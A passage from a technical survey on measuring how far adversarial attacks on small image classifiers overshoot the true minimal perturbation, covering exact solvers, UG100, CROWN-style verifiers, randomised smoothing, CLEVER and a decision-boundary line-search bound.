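Marro and Lombardi's 2023 comparison of distances is by far the largest. They trained nine small networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining three architectures with ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training. The networks had 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. After dropping images that crashed the solver, they had 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They measured all distances in the maximum norm.

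For each image, they ran seven attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. They then ran MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues, allowing up to two hours for the main run. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time. The table shows how much each attack's distance, at its strongest settings, exceeds the solver's on average. It also gives R², the share of the variation in distances explained by a straight-line fit between the attack's distances and the true ones.

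| Attack | Excess, MNIST | R², MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 | R², CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 0.966 | 20.0% | 0.934 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| Fast gradient method | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
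| Closest of all seven | 4.09% | 0.992 | 2.21% | 0.997 |

(The basic iterative method is a close relative of PGD, and its CIFAR-10 figure leaves out the 8% of images on which it failed. The fast gradient method moves along the gradient's signs once.)

The pool was far more accurate than any of its members, so on these networks some attacks did well on inputs where others did poorly. The Brendel–Bethge attack has a poor average, but removing it raises the pool's excess on MNIST from 4.09% to 6.76%, the largest increase from removing any one attack. More computation didn't reliably help. A version of the pool that used less computation was slightly worse on MNIST, at 4.65%, and slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 2.04%.

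The pool's excess varied by network, from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on an adversarially trained MNIST network. On that MNIST network, the pool came within one grey level (1/255) of the true distance for only 49% of the images.

Marro and Lombardi published the exact and heuristic adversarial examples as a dataset, UG100, against which others can test new attacks.

### The missing Euclidean check

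UG100's exact distances can't show how accurate DDN is, because they are in the maximum norm and DDN works only in the Euclidean norm. An exact maximum-norm distance gives only loose bounds on the Euclidean one. For an image with n pixel values, the Euclidean minimum is at least as large as the maximum-norm minimum and at most √n times as large. With 784 pixels and an exact maximum-norm distance of 0.05, the Euclidean minimum could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4. FMN has a maximum-norm version that one could test against UG100 directly.

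An exact Euclidean check is possible in principle. Tjeng and colleagues show that it keeps the same constraints but changes the objective to the sum of squared changes to the input, which requires a solver for quadratic objectives. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) points out that solving the problem inside every affine piece of the network and taking the smallest perturbation also gives the exact minimum. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, says that verifiers which move from piece to piece around the input work better in the Euclidean norm than in the maximum norm. We found no published comparison of DDN, ALMA or the Euclidean Carlini–Wagner attack with exact minima, though one may exist.

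Recent work hasn't clearly filled the gap either. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against changes to a fixed number of pixels, from three to six. It settled 2,799 of 3,189 cases, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes each, but its success rate fell from 99.8% at three pixels to 86.6% at five. Scionis and colleagues still compare their attacks with the best result from a pool of attacks rather than exact minima.

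### Correcting an attack distance

Marro and Lombardi observe that an inaccurate attack can still be useful if its error is predictable. If an attack always overshot by exactly 10%, dividing by 1.1 would give the true distance. On CIFAR-10, the distances found by uniform noise are on average 13 times too large, yet a straight line predicts the true distance from them about as well as from the distances found by Carlini–Wagner.

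So one can solve a sample of inputs exactly, fit a line to the pairs of attack distance and true distance, and apply that line to new inputs:

estimated d(x) = k · a(x) + e.

The simplest version divides the attack distance by one plus the average excess. Suppose the pool returns 0.100 for a new image on the MNIST network with an average excess of 8.76%. The estimated minimum is 0.100/1.0876, or about 0.092. On the MNIST network with the smallest average excess, 1.51%, the same distance would give about 0.0985, so the correction has to use the excess measured on the network being attacked.

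A single estimate doesn't show how far off it might be. Marro and Lombardi therefore also use quantile regression, which fits a line so that a chosen share of the true distances falls below it. As an invented example, suppose the 50% line is 0.93 · a(x) − 0.001 and the 1% line is 0.88 · a(x) − 0.001. An attack distance of 0.100 then gives a middle estimate of 0.092 and a cautious one of 0.087. A user who needs robustness up to 0.090 would accept this image on the middle estimate but reject it on the cautious one.

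They tested the method by fitting the lines on four fifths of the solved images and checking them on the rest. The share of true distances below the 1% line was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and averaged 4.1% in the other. The 99% line was less accurate, and on one network only 90% of true distances fell below it. This matters less because the attack distance is already a proven upper limit on the true distance.

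For many purposes, such an estimate is more useful than a raw attack distance, but it isn't a certificate. The 1% line is, by design, wrong for about one image in a hundred, and nothing indicates which one. A high R² can also hide large relative errors at small distances. With an R² of 0.99, the typical deviation from the line is a tenth of the typical spread of the distances. If the distances vary by about 0.05 from image to image, the deviation is about 0.005, which is small for an image at a distance of 0.1 but half the distance for an image at 0.01.

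A more basic limitation is that the line describes only inputs and networks like those in the sample. A small region of errors that the attacks miss changes neither a(x) nor the estimate. Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not hold for other data or other defences. With gradient masking, for example, the line fitted to the original sample could make far too small a correction.

Fitting the line also requires exact distances, which a solver can't compute for large networks, so the coefficients would have to come from smaller ones. Marro and Lombardi's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classify only 48% to 56% of images correctly. It is unclear whether the attacks' errors on these networks resemble their errors on a modern network with millions of parameters.

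### Inputs on which the solver runs out of time

Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the solver hadn't proved the minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If attacks do worse on those images, the published errors are too small.

The solved cases aren't a random sample. In the 2017 study, the average Carlini–Wagner distance on the ordinary network was 0.042 over the 38 solved cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the average over the 52 unsolved cases was about 0.078, nearly twice that of the solved ones. For the unsolved cases, Carlini and colleagues recorded the closest example that Reluplex had found before time ran out. Including these cases lowers the average reduction from 11.6% to 6.0%, but their reductions are only lower limits on the attack's error, because Reluplex might have found closer examples with more time.

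How much this could matter depends on the network. On one CIFAR-10 network in the 2023 study, the solver proved the minimum for only 56% of the images, and the pool's excess on those was 1.4%. If the excess on the other 44% were 20%, the average over all images would be 9.5%.

Some evidence suggests that the bias isn't that large. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, the solver finished every image under all three kinds of training, and the pool's excess was only 2.1% to 3.1%. The largest excess, 8.76%, came from a network on which the solver finished 97% of the images. But the architecture without time-outs is also the smallest, with 1,922 parameters, and the images that a solver can't finish on larger networks may be difficult for attacks too.

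Dropping the unfinished images also discards useful information. Tjeng and colleagues note that a solver stopped early still gives a valid bound, and a binary search still gives its last lower limit. If Reluplex has ruled out adversarial examples up to a distance of 0.060 when time runs out, and the attack found one at 0.078, then the attack distance for that image is certified to be at most 1.3 times the exact minimum.

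## Certified lower bounds from verifiers and Lipschitz constants

DDN and ALMA do not estimate their own error, but a separate computation on the same network can bound it. If b(x) is a positive certified lower bound on the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example, then the distance a(x) found by an attack is at most a(x)/b(x) times the true minimum.

The simplest such computation uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. Suppose the margin at x is 1.2 and changes by at most 4 per unit. Over a distance r it can fall by at most 4r, so it stays positive as long as r is below 1.2/4, which gives b(x) = 0.30. If DDN finds an adversarial example at distance 0.42, the minimal distance lies between 0.30 and 0.42, and DDN's distance is at most 0.42/0.30 = 1.4 times the minimal one.

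The attack also makes the proof easier because it shows that d(x) is at most 0.42. The Lipschitz constant therefore only has to hold within 0.42 of x, where the network may be less steep than elsewhere. If the margin changes by at most 3.2 per unit of distance in that ball, b(x) rises to 0.375 and the factor falls to 1.12.

### A product of layer norms

For an already trained network, the easiest Lipschitz constant to compute comes from the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For the margin over one rival class, the last layer reduces to the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. After the norms have been computed once, each b(x) takes a single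 forward pass.

The result is usually far too small to be useful. If each of 20 layers has norm 2, the product is about a million, and a margin of 1.2 proves a distance of only about 0.000001. The network reaches that steepness only if each layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. The product also counts every ReLU as fully on, including those that output zero everywhere near x. (Networks trained for a small Lipschitz constant avoid much of this loss.)

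The product even depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can make the product larger.

### One small network by hand

Take an image with two pixels, and let p and q be the changes to them. The network has two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, 2p + 2q), h₂ = max(0, p − q), m = 1 − ½h₁ − h₂.

The margin is 1 at x and zero at p = 0.5 and q = 0, so d(x) is at most 0.5. Suppose an attack has returned 0.55.

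The first layer has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so its norm is the length of the longer row, 2.83. The output weights have length 1.12. The product of the two norms is 3.16, which gives b(x) = 0.316.

Interval bounds compute the range of each ReLU's input separately. Within a distance ε of x, 2p + 2q is at most 2.83ε and p − q is at most 1.41ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 1.41ε − 1.41ε, so b(x) is 0.354. This bound is still loose, because h₁ is largest when q = p and h₂ is largest when q = −p, and no single perturbation maximizes both.

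Linear bound propagation keeps track of p and q by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. If a ReLU's input z lies between −U and U, its output is never above (z + U)/2. So

h₁ ≤ p + q + 1.41ε and h₂ ≤ ½(p − q) + 0.71ε.

Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ 1 − p − 1.41ε.

The terms in q have cancelled. Since p is at most ε, the margin is at least 1 − 2.41ε, and b(x) is 0.414.

Branch and bound then splits the problem according to whether a ReLU is on or off. Where 2p + 2q is negative, h₁ is exactly zero, and the same calculation gives m ≥ 1 − 1.41ε, which rules out adversarial examples closer than 0.707. Where 2p + 2q is positive, h₁ equals 2p + 2q, so

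m ≥ 1 − 1.5p − 0.5q − 0.71ε ≥ 1 − 2.29ε,

which rules them out only up to 0.437. The overall bound is the smaller of the two, 0.437.

Splitting this weaker branch again on h₂ removes the last approximation. If h₂ is off, the margin is 1 − p − q, which stays positive up to a distance of 0.707. If h₂ is on, the margin is 1 − 2p, which stays positive up to a distance of 0.5. Therefore b(x) is 0.5. The known adversarial example is also at distance 0.5, so d(x) is exactly 0.5.

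| Method | b(x) | Certified error factor for an attack distance of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.316 | 1.74 |
| Interval bounds | 0.354 | 1.56 |
| Linear bound propagation | 0.414 | 1.33 |
| One split | 0.437 | 1.26 |
| Two splits | 0.500 | 1.10 |

The attack really is 1.10 times too far, so the rest of each factor comes from a weak proof.

### CROWN and β-CROWN

CROWN is the best-known form of linear bound propagation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced it and reported useful lower bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, including networks that don't use ReLUs.

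For a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, replaces each ReLU with a line, expresses the ReLU inputs in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats until only the input is left. The result is an affine function that is never above the true margin, and its minimum over a ball has an exact formula.

A ReLU with a negative weight needs a line above it, as in the small network, and one with a positive weight needs a line below it. The line below can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. α-CROWN refines the method by improving these slopes with gradient ascent. Stopping the ascent early gives a weaker but still valid bound.

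CROWN needs limits on every ReLU's input to draw the lines. It computes these limits in the same way, layer by layer, starting from the first layer. Tighter limits lead to tighter lines, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that, under a consistency condition on the lines, tightening the lines never lowers the final bound.

These bounds apply to one fixed ε. To get a distance, Weng and colleagues use binary search to find the largest ε at which the lower bound on the margin is positive. The limits on the ReLUs change with ε, so each step of the search repeats the whole computation. They also recommend bounding the difference between the two classes' scores directly, because separate bounds on the two scores may correspond to different inputs.

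DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack all returned about 1.0 on the one-dimensional network from earlier. CROWN's bound on the margin stays positive up to ε = 0.3 on that network, so the certified error factor is 1.0/0.3 ≈ 3.3, which is also the true error factor. The bound reaches zero at u = −0.3, and running the network there confirms that this point is the adversarial example the attacks missed. A verifier's worst point isn't always adversarial, but checking it takes only one forward pass.

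β-CROWN adds branch and bound. Each branch comes with restrictions, such as 2p + 2q ≥ 0, and these can rule out the point where the affine bound is lowest. β-CROWN takes account of a restriction by subtracting β(2p + 2q) from the affine bound, with β ≥ 0. Inside the branch the subtraction can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid, and a well-chosen β raises its minimum over the whole ball. (In the small network the best β is zero.)

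ALMA can't turn weak duality into a certificate, but β-CROWN can, because it minimises an affine function over a ball, and there is a formula for that minimum. Every β therefore gives a true lower bound.

Verification can be slow because k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^k branches, although most branches need no further splitting once their bounds are positive. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it settles every query given enough time, and they point out that it settles only some queries under a time limit.

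### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on machines of equal cost. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In July 2026 it had thirteen tools and 24 main benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods above and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main queries on a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card. Some of its results:

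| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
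| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard queries on six certifiably trained networks | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |

In 2018, a single query on the collision-avoidance networks could take hours. Many of these queries now take about two seconds. On CIFAR-100, many proofs took 19 to 25 seconds, and the quickest took under three.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query on VGG-16 but only 62% of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. In some of the VGG-16 queries, only one pixel can change, so most ReLUs cannot switch between active and inactive. In the transformer queries, every pixel can change by up to 1/255, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU.

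These rates also depend on how the queries were selected. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify, so α,β-CROWN's success rate would be higher on images chosen without this filter. But the benchmark's networks were trained with CROWN, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks.

A lower bound on a distance also takes several verifier queries. Six steps of binary search with a limit of 100 seconds each can take ten minutes per image. In the 2018 tests, DDN attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 48 seconds. A reasonable approach would be to attack every image and run the verifier on only a sample.

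Users of these bounds also have to trust the verifier, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply checkable proofs of robustness. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The verifier ACT reported all 200 transformer queries as proved, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. But ACT did much worse than the leaders on the CIFAR-100 networks, and Ladner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

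### Measured gaps

The measured gaps between attacks and certified bounds vary widely, and reached a factor of 5 in the MNIST comparison described earlier. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tested whether better linear bounds would narrow the gap. It compared a fast greedy method, closely related to CROWN, with a linear program that optimises over all layers together. The linear program needed much more computation but didn't improve the bounds enough to close the gap. To narrow it substantially, a verifier has to split ReLUs or bound several of them jointly.

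Splitting can narrow the gap a lot on networks that were trained for verification. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the six certifiably trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 network, it proved 35.5% of the images robust to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and left 1.3% undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. An attack whose result falls in this range overestimates robust accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but a weaker attack can miss adversarial examples that the verifier found and give any figure up to 57.2%, the network's accuracy without an attack. On a wider network tested at 2/255, 14.3% of the queries timed out, so the range was 60.3% to 74.6%.

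These figures concern robust accuracy at one ε, not distances, and they hold only for the maximum norm.

### From the maximum norm to the Euclidean norm

A certificate for the maximum norm at ε covers every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. These perturbations form a cube around x, and the largest Euclidean ball around x that fits inside the cube has radius ε. The certificate therefore proves the lower bound b(x) = ε in the Euclidean norm. It doesn't prove a larger one, because any larger ball contains perturbations that change a single pixel by more than ε.

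A maximum-norm certificate at ε covers a cube around the input. The cube's corners are at a Euclidean distance of √n · ε, for n input values, but its nearest faces are only ε away, so the certificate proves a Euclidean bound of only ε. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, √n is about 55. A certificate at 2/255 therefore covers some perturbations of length 0.43 but proves a Euclidean bound of only 0.0078. If ALMA returns 0.38, the certified error factor is 48, even if 0.38 is the exact minimum. Converting a Euclidean certificate to the maximum norm can also weaken the bound by up to a factor of √n. A Euclidean certificate at 0.5 proves a maximum-norm bound of only 0.5/55, or about 0.009.

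Running the verifier on a Euclidean ball from the start avoids the conversion, as CROWN did for the small network above. But bound propagation can bring back some of the loss inside the network. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) explains that it chooses its lines as if the inputs filled a whole box around the ball, which can increase the effective radius, and make the final bounds too cautious, by a factor of √n. In the small network, separate lines for the two ReLUs gave 0.414 instead of 0.5 because they didn't account for the fact that the two inputs can't both be at their largest inside a ball. Brau and colleagues likewise describe β-CROWN as better suited to the maximum norm. An informative error factor for DDN or ALMA therefore needs a fast verifier with tight Euclidean bounds.

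### CLEVER: a Lipschitz constant from samples

CLEVER needs less computation than a proof because it only estimates how steep the margin gets near x. It draws batches of random points from a ball around x, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and records the largest value in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the maxima of samples, to these records to estimate the largest value anywhere in the ball. The CLEVER score is the margin at x divided by this estimate, capped at the ball's radius.

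The method works in the Euclidean norm and needs only gradients, so it runs on large ImageNet networks. It is also better than assuming the steepest sampled point is the steepest overall, because the fitted distribution allows for steeper points that the sample missed.

But the estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be too low. Suppose the margin is 1.2, the true constant is 4 and the fit gives 3.2. The score is then 0.375 instead of 0.30. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.33, the score is not a lower bound on the minimal distance, and an error factor computed from it is wrong. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments. More samples make them less likely but can't rule them out, because a steep region may fill a tiny share of a ball with hundreds of dimensions. Brau and colleagues say that CLEVER provides a lower bound whose accuracy depends on the number of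 samples. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) more precisely calls it an estimate of a lower bound.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with Carlini–Wagner distances for 100 images on each of three ImageNet networks. On most images the score was slightly below the attack distance, which they took as a sign that the attack was close to optimal. The small gap is some evidence of this, because the two numbers come from different procedures. But both numbers could be too large, since a steep region that CLEVER's samples missed might also contain the adversarial example that the attack missed.

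SLOPE, another sampling estimate in the same study, gave values well above the distances at which attacks had succeeded. Those distances are upper bounds on the minimum adversarial distance, so SLOPE's values can't have been lower bounds. The same check can show that a CLEVER score is too high, but only if the attack finds an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score.

### Randomised smoothing: a proof about another classifier

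Randomised smoothing does prove a bound, and in the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues trace it to Cohen and colleagues. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new, smoothed classifier. If the original network returns the winning class with probability at least P, for P above one half, no perturbation shorter than

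σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and P = 0.9, the bound is 0.32.

The proof uses only the network's answers, so it works for any architecture and size. However, estimating P from samples takes many forward passes, and the resulting bound holds only at a chosen level of confidence. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, one can be 99.9% confident that P is at least 0.99993, which gives a bound of about 3.8σ. Unlike CLEVER's error, the chance that this bound is wrong is known, and more samples can make it as small as one likes.

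However, the bound does not apply to the original network at x. Suppose the original network misclassifies a tiny pocket of inputs at distance 0.01. The noise almost never lands there, so P hardly changes and the smoothed classifier keeps its bound of 0.32, but the original network's minimal distance is at most 0.01. If DDN misses the pocket and returns 0.42, dividing by 0.32 gives 1.3, although 0.42 is at least 42 times the minimal distance.

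Smoothing gives a valid error factor only if the attack also targets the smoothed classifier. If an attack on that classifier returns a distance of 0.48 and the certified lower bound is 0.32, the attack's distance is at most 1.5 times the minimum, at the chosen confidence level. This attack takes many more passes than one on the original network, because each evaluation of the smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of the input. The extra computation is worthwhile for somebody who plans to use the smoothed classifier anyway, but it doesn't show how accurate DDN was on an ordinary network.

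## A bound on the error from the shape of the decision boundary

Verifiers can take minutes per image on an ordinary network, and randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier rather than the original. The shape of the decision boundary can also give a lower bound on the minimal distance. If the boundary near x is almost flat and the gradient's direction barely changes between x and the boundary, the minimal distance should be only slightly shorter than the straight line from x to the boundary along the gradient at x.

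Brau and colleagues released this idea as a preprint in January 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023. They prove that it works for inputs close enough to the boundary. How close depends on the network's derivatives, and they didn't compute that distance for any real network.

### A straight line to the first crossing

The method computes the margin's gradient once, at x, and then moves in a straight line in the opposite direction until the margin first reaches zero, at a distance t(x) from x. In the two-pixel example from earlier, with margin 1 − p − q² and x = (0, 0.5), t(x) = 0.457, while the minimal distance to the boundary is 0.442.

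Brau and colleagues offer two versions for more than two classes. The closest-boundary version draws a line for each rival class, along the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and the rival's, and keeps the shortest. The fast-outer-boundary version draws a single line along the gradient of the margin, so it needs far fewer passes when there are many classes. However, the theorem requires smoothness. The gap to each rival is smooth if the scores are, but the margin still has kinks wherever two rivals tie.

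Once the direction is fixed, finding the crossing is a one-dimensional problem. The bisection version tests a large distance and halves it repeatedly, then bisects using the smallest tested distance at which the classifier errs as the upper end. After the first gradient, this requires only forward passes.

The search can miss the first crossing, though. Suppose the classifier errs between 0.3 and 0.4 along the line and again beyond 0.9, and the search tests 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Only the test at 1 finds an error, and the bisection then settles at 0.9. This is merely too long as an attack result, but it leads to a false lower bound. Dividing 0.9 by a factor of 1.46 gives 0.62, even though there is an adversarial example at 0.3.

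### What the theorem guarantees

For every factor ρ above √2 and up to 2, there is a distance σ such that

t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x)

for all inputs closer than σ to the boundary. These inputs form a tube around the boundary with radius σ. The second inequality holds everywhere, since the crossing is itself a successful perturbation. The first is the new part, and for smaller values of ρ it holds only in a narrower tube.

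To use the theorem, one doesn't need to know in advance whether x is inside the tube. If it is, d(x) is at least t(x)/ρ. If it isn't, d(x) is at least σ. So every input has the lower bound

b(x) = min(t(x)/ρ, σ),

and where the line never meets the boundary, x must be outside the tube and b(x) is σ.

This bound concerns the network and the input, so it applies to the result of any attack. Suppose σ is proved to be above 0.50 for ρ = 1.461, the line search returns t = 0.50, and DDN finds an adversarial example at distance 0.42. Then b(x) is 0.50/1.461 = 0.342, and DDN's perturbation is at most 0.42/0.342 = 1.23 times the minimum length. The same calculation works for ALMA or the Carlini–Wagner attack. If the other attack returns more than 0.50, one can keep the line search's adversarial example instead, which is at most 1.461 times as far away as the nearest one.

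The theorem is less useful when the line search is accurate. For an affine classifier, the line is the shortest route, so t equals d, but the theorem guarantees only a lower bound of t/ρ on d. Since ρ must be above 1.41, the theorem cannot certify an error factor below 1.41, even when the answer is exact.

### Why the line can't be much too long

Let p be the boundary point nearest to x, at distance r. The segment from x to p meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient at p, but the line search uses the gradient at x. Suppose the angle between the two gradients is at most θ. If the boundary were a plane, the line would meet it within a distance of r/cos θ.

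The boundary may bend, of course. Suppose that within distance r of p it stays close to its tangent plane at p, never more than τr to either side, where τ is a small number. The boundary then lies inside a slab, and the line must have crossed it by the time it reaches the slab's far side. This happens after at most

(1 + τ) r / cos θ.

The slab confines the boundary only inside the ball of radius r around p, so the line has to reach the far side before it leaves the ball. It does so if τ is at most cos 2θ, and Brau and colleagues set τ to this maximum. Because 1 + cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ, the limit on the line's length becomes 2r cos θ, and ρ is 2 cos θ.

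Choosing θ involves a trade-off between the two requirements. If θ is close to zero, the boundary may bend a lot, but the gradient must keep almost the same direction, and ρ is close to 2. If θ is close to 45 degrees, the gradient may turn a lot, but the boundary must be almost flat, and ρ is close to √2.

### How wide the tube is

Two numbers determine how far from the boundary both requirements hold. They are g, the smallest length of the margin's gradient in the tube, and the curvature bound H over the same tube.

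The gradients at x and p differ by at most Hr, and the gradient at p has length at least g. The sine of the angle between them is therefore at most Hr/g, so the angle is at most θ when r is at most (g/H) sin θ.

For the slab, let q be another boundary point within distance r of p. The margin is zero at both points, so its change from p to q is zero. Because of curvature, this change can differ from the linear estimate given by the gradient at p, but by at most ½Hr². The linear estimate is therefore at most ½Hr² in size. Dividing by the gradient's length puts q within Hr²/(2g) of the tangent plane, which is at most τr if r is at most 2τg/H.

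The published appendix reaches similar conditions through a flawed argument. Brau and colleagues bound the effects of curvature using the sum of absolute changes, then replace that sum with the Euclidean distance. But for n pixels the sum can be √n times the Euclidean distance, or 28 times for an MNIST digit, so a limit on the Euclidean distance doesn't impose the same limit on the sum. In the slab step, they also consider curvature only on the boundary, although the segment from p to q generally leaves the boundary.

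Neither slip invalidates the result. Their condition for the angle, r ≤ ½(1 − cos θ) g/H, is stricter than the bound r ≤ (g/H) sin θ derived above, so it is sufficient. Their condition for the slab has the same form as the one above and only requires H to be taken over the whole tube.

They then choose θ to make the guaranteed radius as large as possible. The angle condition loosens as θ grows, while the slab condition tightens, so the best choice makes them equal:

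½(1 − cos θ) = 2 cos 2θ.

Writing c for cos θ turns this into 8c² + c − 5 = 0, with the solution c ≈ 0.7305. The angle is about 43 degrees, and the factor, which they call ρ*, is 2c ≈ 1.461. The radius is at least

σ ≥ 0.135 · g/H.

The Euclidean derivation gives a much wider tube for the same factor. At a distance of s · g/H, the sine of the angle is at most s and τ can be as small as s/2, so the line is at most (1 + s/2)/√(1 − s²) times the minimum distance to the boundary. This factor reaches 1.461 at s ≈ 0.51, a distance nearly four times the published radius. Most of the difference arises because Brau and colleagues use a stricter angle condition than necessary and always give the slab its maximum thickness.

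These formulas require that the tube contain no stationary points, where the gradient is zero, because g would then be zero too. They also require that σ not exceed the radius of the tube over which g and H were taken. In the published proof, every input in the tube must have a unique nearest boundary point. The boundary must also be bounded. Brau and colleagues give a counterexample in which the boundary follows the curve y = sin(x²), whose waves get ever closer together, so no tube of fixed width has a unique nearest boundary point for every input. They make the boundary bounded by changing the network's outputs far from all real data, which does no harm.

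In the two-pixel example, the gradient's length is at least 1 everywhere and the curvature is 2, so the published radius is 0.067. The input is 0.442 from the boundary, far outside the tube, so the theorem gives only b(x) = 0.067. The wider radius raises the bound to 0.256. The distance found by the line search was just 3% too long, but the theorem can't guarantee an error nearly that small.

Since σ is a single number for the whole boundary, one sharp bend makes it small for every input, even if the bend is far from any real image. As with Lipschitz constants, we need to know g and H only near an input to bound the error there.

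### The line search on real networks

Brau and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with one network each. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, and a compact network for GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes).

They had no exact distances to compare with, so their reference distance for each image is the shortest that DeepFool, DDN, or an iterative penalty attack found. The penalty attack resembles Carlini–Wagner and searches over penalty weights by bisection, with up to 10,000 iterations for each weight. The means below cover correctly classified images on which the methods converged and whose reference distance was below 2.0 for MNIST and GTSRB or 0.5 for the other two. The line search is the closest-boundary version with bisection.

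| Dataset | Reference | Iterative penalty | DDN | DeepFool | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.172 | 1.198 | 1.287 | 1.526 | 1.467 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.318 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.338 | 0.346 | 0.483 |
| GTSRB | 1.204 | 1.262 | 1.343 | 1.516 | 1.667 |

As an attack, the line search is fast but inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 the iterative penalty attack needed 50,609 evaluations per image and DDN needed 1,000, with each evaluation consisting of a forward and a backward pass. The line search needed about 17 evaluations per rival class, nearly all of them forward passes only, for a total of roughly 160 passes against DDN's 2,000. But its average distance was 71% above the reference, while DDN's was 19% above. On the other datasets the line search was 25% to 51% above the reference and DDN was 10% to 12% above. These percentages understate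 the errors if the reference itself is too large.

The line search was much more accurate near the boundary, as the theorem predicts. To see how far from the boundary the factor ρ* held, Brau and colleagues took a random 60% of each test set and looked for images where t was more than 1.461 times the reference distance. Their estimate of σ is the smallest reference distance among these images.

| Dataset | Estimated σ at ρ* | Images within it | Share of the images tested |
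|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | 970 | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 715 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 852 | 16% |
| GTSRB | 0.58 | 745 | 14% |

So even if these estimates were correct, t/ρ* would be a valid lower bound mainly for images that the network was already close to misclassifying. The shares would be even smaller without the cut-offs at 2.0 and 0.5. For example, only about 9% of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are within the estimated σ.

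The other versions of the method had smaller tubes. With a single line for all classes, the estimated σ fell from 0.13 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.58 to 0.15 on GTSRB. Replacing bisection with Newton's method lowered it to 0.00 on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues suspect that Newton's method sometimes finds a later crossing instead of the first.

### Violations and the comparison with CLEVER

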